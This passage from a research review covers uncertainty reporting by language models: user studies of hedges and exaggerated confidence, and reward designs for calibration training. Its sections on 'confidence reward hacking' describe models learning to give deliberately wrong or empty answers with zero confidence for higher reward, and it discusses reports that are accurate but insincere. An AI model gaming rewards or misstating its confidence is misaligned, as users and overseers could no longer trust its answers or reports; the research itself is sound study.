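| Message and description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong choices | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

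Hedges on wrong choices helped people about as much as seeing the board, but the researchers placed those hedges using the answer key, which a deployed system wouldn't have. When the researchers used the model's own uncertainty instead, people did no better than with the description alone. About 69% of those hedges fell on wrong choices, barely more than the 64% expected from random placement. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong choices that had no hedge (62%, up from 56%), though this could be chance.

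Someone who rejected every choice would have been correct 64% of the time. If accepting a wrong choice is as bad as rejecting a right one, even the ideally placed hedges improve on that by only three percentage points.

### Spotting errors without being able to fix them

Most chat answers come with an explanation rather than a probability, and readers judge the model's confidence from the explanation. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these judgments with the models' token-based confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' token-based confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. Readers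 also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers chose questions to cover low and high model confidence about evenly, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. Readers would probably overestimate less on an ordinary mix of questions.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. On those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated than with the default explanations, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

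The hedges helped people recognise doubtful answers, but people had no better answers to replace them with, so their own answers were no more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, people also had to pick an answer, and they picked the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

The calculations for an ideal user assumed that checking an answer was always possible and always worth the same. If people can only fall back on their own answer, rejecting the model's changes their chance of being right by $h - p$, where $h$ is their own accuracy on such questions and $p$ is the model's. The model that is right on 90% of 50 easy questions and half of 50 hard ones gets 70 right in total. If it reports 0.9 on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones, someone who would get 70% of the hard ones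 right alone can use the report to pick those out and answer them, which raises the total to 80. Someone who would get only 40% of the hard ones right should accept every answer, with or without the report. Poelitz and colleagues describe this problem in a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, where confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI.

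An experiment should therefore measure people's unaided accuracy separately for questions where the model is confident and questions where it isn't. If people do no better than the model on questions where it isn't confident, the report can help only by prompting them to consult another source.

### Miscalibration that users miss

Even people who know something the model doesn't can make worse decisions if the model's stated confidence is wrong. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people which of three US cities a photo showed, before and after advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and participants never learned which answers were right.

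| Average stated confidence | Gain in accuracy after advice | Noticed the miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% (calibrated) | 11.9 points | – |
| 80% (overconfident) | 7.2 points | 26% |

The losses of about five points are 0.6 to 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a ten-point shift in the confidence score. People followed more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more right advice from the underconfident one. The experiment shows that people decide better with calibrated scores than with miscalibrated ones. Because every group saw a score, it doesn't show whether calibrated scores are better than none.

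Warning people didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave feedback on ten practice photos. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but these groups still gained only 7 to 8 points, against 12.5 for the group with the calibrated AI. They had also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before. The warning may be partly responsible, because its example of overconfidence was an AI that reports 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

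People can learn to correct for errors in an AI's confidence numbers if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the result after each of 50 trials. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with an AI whose confidence was not shifted up or down (86%). Another group, whose AI was more often right when its confidence was low, reached only 69%, and 44% of its members never properly learned the pattern.

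The task made learning unusually easy. An ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly from the confidence alone, far more than language models' stated confidence allows. Participants also had no real knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's answer, because the visual task they saw had no solution. The experiment shows that people can correct for consistent exaggeration, but users who rarely find out whether an answer was right are more like the people in the city-photo experiment.

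### When exaggeration helped

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found instead that people decided better when the advice looked more confident than its accuracy justified. Participants chose between two options on a sliding scale, which also showed how sure they were. They then saw the advice as a marker on the same scale and could move their answer. The four tasks were dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and guessing people's incomes from census data. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

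People often discounted this advice. They left their answer where it was about half the time, although they knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time. The researchers trained one small neural network to predict whether a person would move and another to predict how far. They then looked for the change to the displayed confidence that would most improve the predicted final answers. If $A$ is the log-odds of the original advice, positive for one option and negative for the other, the displayed probability is

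$$g(A) = \sigma\bigl(\text{sign}(A)\,(\alpha|A| + \beta)\bigr)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the advice unchanged, while setting $\beta = 1$ raises 60% to 80% and 90% to 96%. The formula never changes which option the advice favours. The fitted $\beta$ was large, so even weak advice looked fairly confident.

Raising the confidence displayed with advice can improve decisions. Suppose someone follows advice only if its stated confidence is at least 10 points above their own. They are 70% sure of one of two options, and the advice favours the other at 75%, so they keep their choice. If the advice is right in 60% of such disagreements, they are right in 40%. Displaying 85% instead of 75% makes them switch, which raises that to 60%.

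The researchers tested the fitted formula on 200 new participants in the US, randomly assigned to see the original or the exaggerated advice. Final accuracy was higher with the exaggerated advice on nearly all the tasks. Among 100 people in the UK, who did only the painting and city tasks, exaggeration raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average (8.5 for paintings and 1.7 for cities). The combined effect was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the figures for each task are rough because each group had only about 25 people per task.

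One likely reason exaggeration helped here but hurt in the experiment by Li and colleagues is that the advice here was much more accurate than the people. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone 64%. If their errors were independent, the advice would be right in 84% of the cases where only one of them was. In the other experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time and people alone 65%, so the same calculation gives only 56%. Almost anything that makes people defer to much better advice will help them. If the advice is only about as good as they are, it matters more which answers they switch on, and raising the stated confidence on every answer doesn't help them choose. Vodrahalli and colleagues also saw larger gains on the tasks with more accurate advice.

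### Calibrating to the person's own confidence

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) gives another reason why calibrated confidence can fail to help people, and proposes it as an explanation for results like this one. Calibration holds on average over everyone who sees a given number, but it needn't hold among the cases where a particular person already leans one way.

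Suppose a doctor should treat a patient if the chance of benefit is above 50%. The table gives that chance for four groups of 25 patients.

| | Doctor leans against treatment | Doctor leans towards treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model's stated chance is 40% | 10% | 70% |
| Model's stated chance is 60% | 80% | 40% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, because the average benefit rate across each row equals its reported confidence. The doctor's leanings are informative too, since 55% of the patients they lean towards treating benefit, compared with 45% of the others. But when both favour treatment, the patient usually doesn't benefit, perhaps because the same misleading symptom influenced both. The best policy treats the 70% and 80% groups and gets 75 of the 100 decisions right. A doctor who becomes more willing to treat as either the model's confidence or their own rises can't follow that policy.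 If they treat the 70% group, they must also treat the 40% group below it, so they get at most 70 right.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that such cases exist even when the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. They call a model human-aligned if the true chance never falls as the model's and the person's confidence rise together. They show that a sensible person can reach the best policy with such a model. One way to make a model human-aligned is to calibrate it separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the doctor would then see 10%, 70%, 80% or 40%, and could treat whenever the number was above 50%.

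But the theory doesn't explain why exaggeration worked. Alignment depends only on the order of the model's confidence levels, and the formula used by Vodrahalli and colleagues keeps that order as long as $\alpha$ is above zero. The formula would turn the 40% and 60% in the table into more extreme numbers and leave the doctor with the same problem. Exaggeration corrects for a listener who gives advice too little weight, but it doesn't add the information missing from the original number, as alignment does.

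*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested alignment in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could revise their guess. The researchers controlled alignment by biasing which cards players saw. Among players whose first guess was poor, those with a well-aligned AI went on to make the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those with a badly aligned one.

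Those groups had seen different cards, so alignment may not account for the whole difference. In a cleaner comparison, players still saw the biased cards, but the AI was recalibrated using data from 302 other players. This raised the rate of best guesses by only about 2 points. The evidence for this improvement was strong for players whose first guess was good and weak for the rest. The recalibration removed less than half of the largest alignment error, so a better one might help more.

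### Whether to adjust a report to its listener

The argument for adjusting reports is that a decision depends on the probability the listener acts on, which can differ from the one on the screen. Li and Steyvers estimate that their participants began by treating a stated 50% as about 65%. If a designer knows how listeners distort a number, showing a different one could give them a more accurate belief. Calibrating the number to the person's own confidence is easier to defend, because it is still a true frequency for people with that level of confidence. But the designer has to ask for the person's own view first and needs data from many similar people.

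Exaggeration is harder to justify because it misstates the evidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say that it isn't suitable for practical use. They scored right and wrong answers symmetrically, but the harm depends on the stakes. Someone who loses 15 points for accepting a wrong answer and gains 1 for accepting a right one should accept only answers with more than about a 94% chance of being right. If the display shows 96% when the true chance is 90%, that person will accept the answer and lose 0.6 points on average. Li and colleagues warn that a company could also use the technique to steer people into choices that are bad for them.

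An exaggeration that helps one listener can also harm another. Suppose someone switches answers whenever the advice is more confident than they are. They are 80% sure, the advice favours the other option at 75%, and in such disagreements their original answer is right 60% of the time. They keep that answer if shown 75%, but switch if the figure is exaggerated to 85%, which lowers their accuracy from 60% to 40%. The UK test suggests that the fitted formula carries over between two groups of online volunteers, but Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't test experts, who have more to lose by deferring.

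The benefit may not last either. Participants in the exaggeration experiments got no feedback on individual questions, and the researchers assumed that people's behaviour stayed fixed. Users who learn that answers marked "96%" are right 90% of the time will discount the figure, as people did within 50 trials when Li and Steyvers gave them feedback. The effect of exaggeration would then last longest among users who never see outcomes, who are also the least able to notice when it harms them. A fair test would run for many rounds with realistic feedback and compare exaggerated confidence, calibrated confidence and no stated confidence.

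## Training on correctness and on scoring rules

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. To predict what the model will learn, one can work out which confidence report would get the highest average reward.

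### Rewarding only correctness

The standard reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$, whatever confidence the model states. This reward therefore does nothing to correct a model that already overstates its confidence.

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else discourages abstention. "I don't know" earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for "I don't know". On these benchmarks, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. This gives developers a reason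 to prefer guessing even if their own training reward doesn't favor it.

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, instead penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text, which is a proper scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues point out that if scaling some of a model's probabilities up or down would lower this penalty, training could easily make that improvement, so a well-trained model should have little miscalibration of that kind. They reprint OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, whose probabilities for multiple-choice options matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. These are token probabilities, so the plots don't show what happened to stated confidence.

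In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) compared the two incentives by training Qwen3 models on 500 multiple-choice questions, with either the logarithmic penalty on the answer alone or the correctness reward on the reasoning and answer together. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the logarithmic penalty produced an accuracy of 81.3% and an ECE of 0.06 for the answer's token probability. The correctness reward produced a higher accuracy of 83.8% but a worse ECE of 0.15, because the model still gave almost every answer a probability close to 1.

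### Rewarding what people prefer

Chat models also learn from human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and its score becomes the reward. The best uncertainty report is then the one the reward model scores highest, which need not depend on whether the answer is right.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models pairs of identical responses, adding a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for responses that people had rejected. The researchers also compared two language models before and after preference training. After training, the models' confidence ratings clustered near the top of the scale.

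There is only indirect evidence that the reward models' bias toward high ratings caused the overconfidence. In the researchers' own experiments, ordinary preference training worsened calibration even though none of its prompts asked for a rating, so few if any of the responses the reward model scored would have contained one. A bias toward a confident tone could have had the same effect, but the experiment with added ratings doesn't measure tone.

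One of their two remedies changes the reward to

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for the answer without its rating, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence. This reward isn't a proper scoring rule. It changes in a straight line with $s$, so the best report is 1 if the model expects an above-average score and 0 if it doesn't. The other remedy retrains the reward model to prefer high ratings on preferred responses and low ratings on rejected ones. On school maths problems, it lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. Neither remedy needs an answer key, but neither specifies what number an answer with a 70% chance of being right should get.

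### Adding a Brier score

With an answer key, a reward can favour the true success rate. The best-known example is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then states its confidence $s$. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

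$$R = y - (s-y)^2$$

For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-s)^2 - (1-p)s^2 = p^2 - (s-p)^2$$

The second term is zero when $s = p$, so the best report is the true success rate, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the best report, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

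The model that gets 90% of 50 easy questions and half of 50 hard ones right receives an average reward of 0.53 per question if it reports 0.9 confidence on the easy questions and 0.5 on the hard ones. Its sincere report, 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.75 on the hard ones, gets 0.4975. The accurate report is therefore rewarded more than the sincere one, but not by much. Being five percentage points off lowers the expected reward by only 0.0025, so training does little to correct small errors.

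Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be uncertain. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

| | HotpotQA, correctness only | HotpotQA, RLCR | Six other datasets, correctness only | Six other datasets, RLCR |
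|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Brier score | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The correctness-only model's scores on HotpotQA are what one would expect if it reported 100% confidence in every answer and was wrong 37% of the time. Reporting 62% confidence in every answer would have lowered its Brier score to about 0.235. Most of RLCR's improvement on HotpotQA therefore came from lowering confidence overall, and the rest from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

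The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, while asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only to 0.34. A separate classifier, trained on the correctness-only model's graded answers, also gave accurate confidence estimates, with an ECE of 0.07. RLCR's clearest advantage over the classifier was on the six other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68 and the classifier's was 0.58.

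An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On some of these datasets, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers added up to more than 1. Results on single datasets can also mislead. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it stated 85 to 100% confidence on everything and happened to get about 90% of those questions right.

### When deliberate errors pay

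Rewarding calibration alone can favor wrong answers. Under a pure Brier reward, $-(s-y)^2$, a model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.25 if it tries to answer correctly and reports 0.5. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and reports zero confidence, it earns 0, the best possible score. Damani and colleagues trained a model with this reward, and its accuracy fell to zero as it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

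Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. The next table, based on their formulas, shows when it is advantageous. In every row, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

| Reward | Expected reward for trying, with the best report | At p = 0.5 | A deliberate error pays when |
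|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | p | 0.50 | never |
| Brier only | −p(1 − p) | −0.25 | p is below 1 |
| Correctness + Brier | p² | 0.25 | never |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | p − 2p(1 − p) | 0 | p is below 0.50 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) | −0.19 | p is below about 0.65 |

Adding 1 point for correctness removes the incentive under the Brier score but not under a logarithmic score of equal weight. Tan and colleagues derive the general conditions. Let $f(s)$ be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence $s$, and $g(s)$ the reward for a wrong one. A reward is safe if:

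1. the slopes satisfy $p f'(p) + (1-p)g'(p) = 0$ for every $p$ between 0 and 1;
2. $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as stated confidence increases;
3. $f(0) \ge g(0)$, which means that a right answer with no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make the true success rate, $p$, the best report. The third gives the model an incentive to answer correctly. When the model reports $p$, the expected reward is $pf(p) + (1-p)g(p)$, and the first condition simplifies its slope to $f(p) - g(p)$. Since $f$ never falls and $g$ never rises as confidence increases, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. If it isn't negative there, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

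RLCR barely passes, since $f(0)$ and $g(0)$ are both 0. A bonus of 1 is the smallest that makes the Brier score safe. No finite bonus is enough for the logarithmic score, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero. Setting a minimum confidence above zero solves this problem.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with these rewards. Its accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs was:

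| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 20% | 6% | 2% |

The unsafe rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions, as the theory predicts. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence instead of attempting an answer.

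The theory is less good at predicting whether a model will learn to fail for a higher reward. On the advanced problems of DeepMath, training with either of the last two rewards in the table reduced accuracy to almost zero. The logarithmic reward lowered accuracy by less than six points at any difficulty level on an easier maths dataset, and by about one point on the original HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward on HotpotQA. One possible reason is that small improvements are still rewarded on most questions. With the logarithmic reward, $f(p) - g(p)$ is negative only when $p$ is below about 0.27. At a success rate of 0.5, a slightly better answer raises the expected reward, so the model would have to try failing outright to learn that failing gives a higher reward.

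A user with a lot at stake may prefer "Unknown" to a guess. But the logarithmic reward fixes the stakes in advance, so a model that fully exploits it will withhold any answer with less than a 65% chance of being right, even from a user who would accept a 40% chance.

Training with a reward that has been proved safe can still lower accuracy. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe has the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score. The model trained with it got 33% of easy DeepMath problems right, compared with 53% for the model trained on correctness only. The proof is about which behaviour earns the most reward, and training may not find that behaviour.

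How a reward treats near misses matters for the same reason. If the true chance is 0.8, the Brier score takes off 0.01 for reporting either 0.7 or 0.9, while the Behavioral Alignment formula takes off about 0.019 for 0.7 and 0.039 for 0.9. Both rewards are highest on average when the model reports 0.8, but Tan and colleagues found that rewards that penalize exaggeration more heavily tended to produce less overconfident models.

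### Rewards averaged over thresholds

A different approach trains the decision to answer or abstain. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried the exam rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. For each training question, they drew a random confidence threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and penalised wrong answers by $t/(1-t)$. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way on maths problems didn't learn to follow the threshold. Its refusal rate hardly changed with $t$, and it refused too often even at $t = 0$, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

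They then had the model state its confidence and let a program apply the threshold. The program accepts the answer if $s \ge t$ and abstains otherwise. An accepted answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and abstaining earns $2t-1$. These are the exam's payoffs, rescaled so that no penalty is infinite, and they make it best to answer when the chance of being right is at least $t$. If every threshold is equally likely, a right answer earns on average

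$$\int_0^s 1\,dt + \int_s^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2s - s^2$$

and a wrong one earns

$$-\int_0^s 1\,dt + \int_s^1 (2t-1)\,dt = -s^2$$

These rewards are identical to RLCR's, since $1-(1-s)^2 = 2s - s^2$, although RLCR was based on a scoring rule and Wu and colleagues started from an exam with penalties. Wu and colleagues also tried a mix of thresholds weighted towards 0 and 1, which leads to a logarithmic reward.

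The main measure is based on the ratio of right to wrong answers among those the model gives. It is the logarithm of the improvement in this ratio when the program applies thresholds, compared with when the model answers everything. On a set of hard maths problems, the small model scored 0.806 and GPT-5 scored 0.207. Because the measure compares each model with itself, this shows that the small model's confidence was good at filtering its own errors, but not that it made fewer errors than GPT-5. On factual questions unlike its training data, the small model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer of them correctly. A model that is usually wrong can match their calibration error by almost always stating low confidence.

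### How the rewards fared in later tests

Two later papers, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), proposed their own methods and also retested RLCR. The table compares how RLCR and correctness-only training perform on questions similar to the training data.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
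|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama 8B, maths (Lee and Lee) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths (Fan and colleagues) | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, code (Fan and colleagues) | 58.1% | 55.3% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

In every test, calibration improved but accuracy fell, by between 0.6 and 7.4 points. Damani and colleagues' finding that RLCR barely reduces accuracy therefore doesn't hold for every model. Their proof still holds, because it shows only that the best policy under RLCR loses no accuracy.

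Calibration can also improve while discrimination gets worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through training with RLCR and two similar methods. ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The example of 100 questions suggests why. A model that reports 1 for every answer has a Brier score of 0.30. Reporting 0.7 for every answer lowers the score to 0.21, and separating easy questions from hard ones lowers it to 0.17. The model can therefore get about 70% of the possible gain without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

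Fan and colleagues found that RLCR's stated confidence clustered on a few values, which right and wrong answers often shared. A user setting a threshold had only 12 to 15 levels to choose from. The researchers' alternative calculates confidence from the relative probabilities of two reserved tokens, instead of having the model write a number, and trains that value directly toward the outcomes. This gave users hundreds of levels.

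A reward that isn't a proper scoring rule can also produce better calibration in practice. Lee and Lee's method has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It adds a penalty when the two confidences differ on a right answer, and another when confidence in the reasoning is high on a wrong answer. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model maximises its expected reward by stating an answer confidence of 0.4, so the reward favours understatement. Yet on maths problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the method reached an ECE of 0.18, compared with 0.22 for RLCR. The models in these tests started out overconfident, so a push toward understatement may have left their stated confidence closer to their accuracy when training ended.

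Yaldiz and colleagues' remedy has the opposite bias. It trains the answer's token probability toward 1 when the answer is right, and toward an even split between the options when it is wrong. With two options and an 80% chance of being right, the optimal probability under this training is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which overstates the chance of being right. The method still lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on a content moderation task from 0.107 to 0.071. A scoring rule's formula therefore indicates which way training pushes, but calibration still has to be tested.

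### From a proper scoring rule to an honest report

Several of these papers describe their rewards as encouraging honesty. Tan and colleagues, for example, write that under strict proper scoring "the only optimal solution is for the LLM to be honest" about its uncertainty. The mathematics supports a weaker claim. In their theorem and in Damani and colleagues' theorem, $p$ is the actual chance that the answer is right, and the model's internal confidence, $b$, doesn't appear.

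The inference that scoring rules lead to honest reports comes from their use in eliciting people's beliefs. A forecaster who wants a high score reports their actual belief, $b$, because that belief stays fixed while they choose what to report.

In training, a program scores the reports against outcomes and adjusts the network, regardless of the model's beliefs or goals. Over many questions, this pushes each report toward the fraction of correct answers among cases that the part of the network producing the report doesn't distinguish. The accurate report is also sincere if the model's internal confidence equals that fraction. Otherwise, the reward favours the accurate report over the sincere one, as it favours 0.9/0.5 over 0.95/0.75.

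The thought experiment by Yona and colleagues about a model trained on conspiracy theories shows the conflict most clearly. The model is certain of a false claim. RLCR gives it −1 if it reports a confidence of 1, and 0 if it reports a confidence of 0 for the same answer. With enough such questions, training would teach the model to express doubt about claims it is sure of, unless training also changed those beliefs.

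Training can also produce accurate confidence scores from a network that doesn't answer the questions. Some forms of reinforcement learning train a second network, called a critic, to predict each attempt's reward. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction as a confidence score and found it a strong baseline. The critic learns by minimizing squared error, so its best prediction is also the true success rate. The prediction comes from a different network, so it can be accurate without being a sincere report of the answering model's confidence.

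The argument from human forecasters does apply to a model that understands the reward and deliberately maximises it. Such a model would report its own belief during training, because no other number would have a better expected score. But it would have no such reason to be honest with a user who doesn't score it.

### Whether internal confidence changes with the report

Suppose RLCR changes a model's reports from 0.95/0.75 to 0.9/0.5. This could happen in at least three ways. The model's internal confidence might fall to 0.9/0.5, and the reports might still express it. The internal confidence might stay the same while a later stage of the network comes to map 0.75 to 0.5. Or the reports might come to depend on something else, such as the topic of the question. All three receive the same reward, so the reward can't favour the first, in which the reports are sincere, and a calibration test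 can't distinguish between them.

Some evidence favours translation. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) compared a model's activations before and after calibration training and found that they were ordered more smoothly from low to high confidence afterwards. The paper interprets this to mean that training taught a late stage of the network to express a signal that was already there. The pattern fits that interpretation, but it doesn't show which activations the model's uncertainty report depends on.

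Fan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When a model writes a confidence number, it also gives some probability to other digits. The researchers averaged over those probabilities instead of using only the written number. On maths problems, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 for the correctness-only model and from 0.831 to 0.852 for the RLCR model. The correctness-only model's probabilities therefore ranked its answers about as well as the RLCR model's. At least in this comparison, RLCR made the model's written numbers more informative but doesn't seem to have given it a better sense of which answers were right.

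Damani and colleagues found a similar result in the reasoning text. They trained one set of classifiers on the RLCR model's reasoning, with the stated confidence removed, and another on the correctness-only model's reasoning. Classifiers with 7 billion parameters predicted correctness about equally well from either text. Smaller classifiers did better with the RLCR text, so its written analysis may make signs of error easier to find without adding new ones.

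Training can also teach a model which questions it tends to get wrong. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) trained models to predict their own accuracy. On test questions, the trained models' confidence had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, compared with 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence. The trained models' confidence came from a probe, so the two figures also differ in how confidence was measured. A model could get much of this gain by learning that it is bad at, say, questions about minor athletes. Its report would then be accurate, but it would describe the model's record on a topic rather than its confidence in the answer at hand. The paper tested how the signals behind trained confidence vary with the similarity between test and training questions, and a tester who wants to distinguish the two should do the same.

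When a model reasons before answering, the token probability of its answer can't show whether its stated confidence is sincere, because that probability mostly measures how reliably the model copies the conclusion of its reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's reasoning on one question with reasoning from another question that had led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92 to 100% of cases and still gave it a probability close to 1. So if a model trained with RLCR states 60% confidence and gives its answer a token probability of 0.99, the mismatch isn't evidence that the report is insincere.

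A better test would follow the same questions through training and measure the model's choices as well as its reports. Suppose a model's stated confidence in a group of answers falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If it also starts to withhold those answers when errors are heavily penalized, its internal confidence has probably fallen too. If it keeps giving them at the same rate, training may have changed only the stated number. This test only works if the model sometimes abstains, and training shouldn't reward abstention, because rewarding it could change the choices directly. Another option is to train the stated number toward a probe's reading of the network instead of toward outcomes, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) does. This ties the report to an internal signal, but makes the report's sincerity depend on what the probe detects.

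## Training for sincerity or for the reader's decisions

Rewards based on outcomes train a model's uncertainty reports to be accurate. Training for sincerity requires a reward that compares the report with a stand-in for the model's internal confidence. Training for usefulness requires a real or simulated reader whose predictions or choices developers can score.

### Rewarding agreement with the model's other answers

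Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, use sampling consistency as the stand-in. Their method, RLMF, has five steps:

1. The model answers a question 32 times and puts a number from 0 to 1 after each sentence.
2. A second language model checks each sentence against the other answers. The share that agree is the sentence's consistency, with unclear cases counting half.
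3. A program rewards each answer, mainly for stating numbers close to the measured consistency.
4. The model judges how well its numbers match its internal confidence, and training gives extra weight to good answers that it judged accurately.
5. After training, another language model rewrites the numbers as hedges.

Let $s_i$ be the stated confidence in sentence $i$, $c_i$ its consistency, $\bar s$ the average stated confidence, and $y$ 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward for an answer with $n$ sentences is

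$$R = \frac{12}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1-(s_i-c_i)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(\bar s-y)^2\bigr] + y + \text{format score}$$

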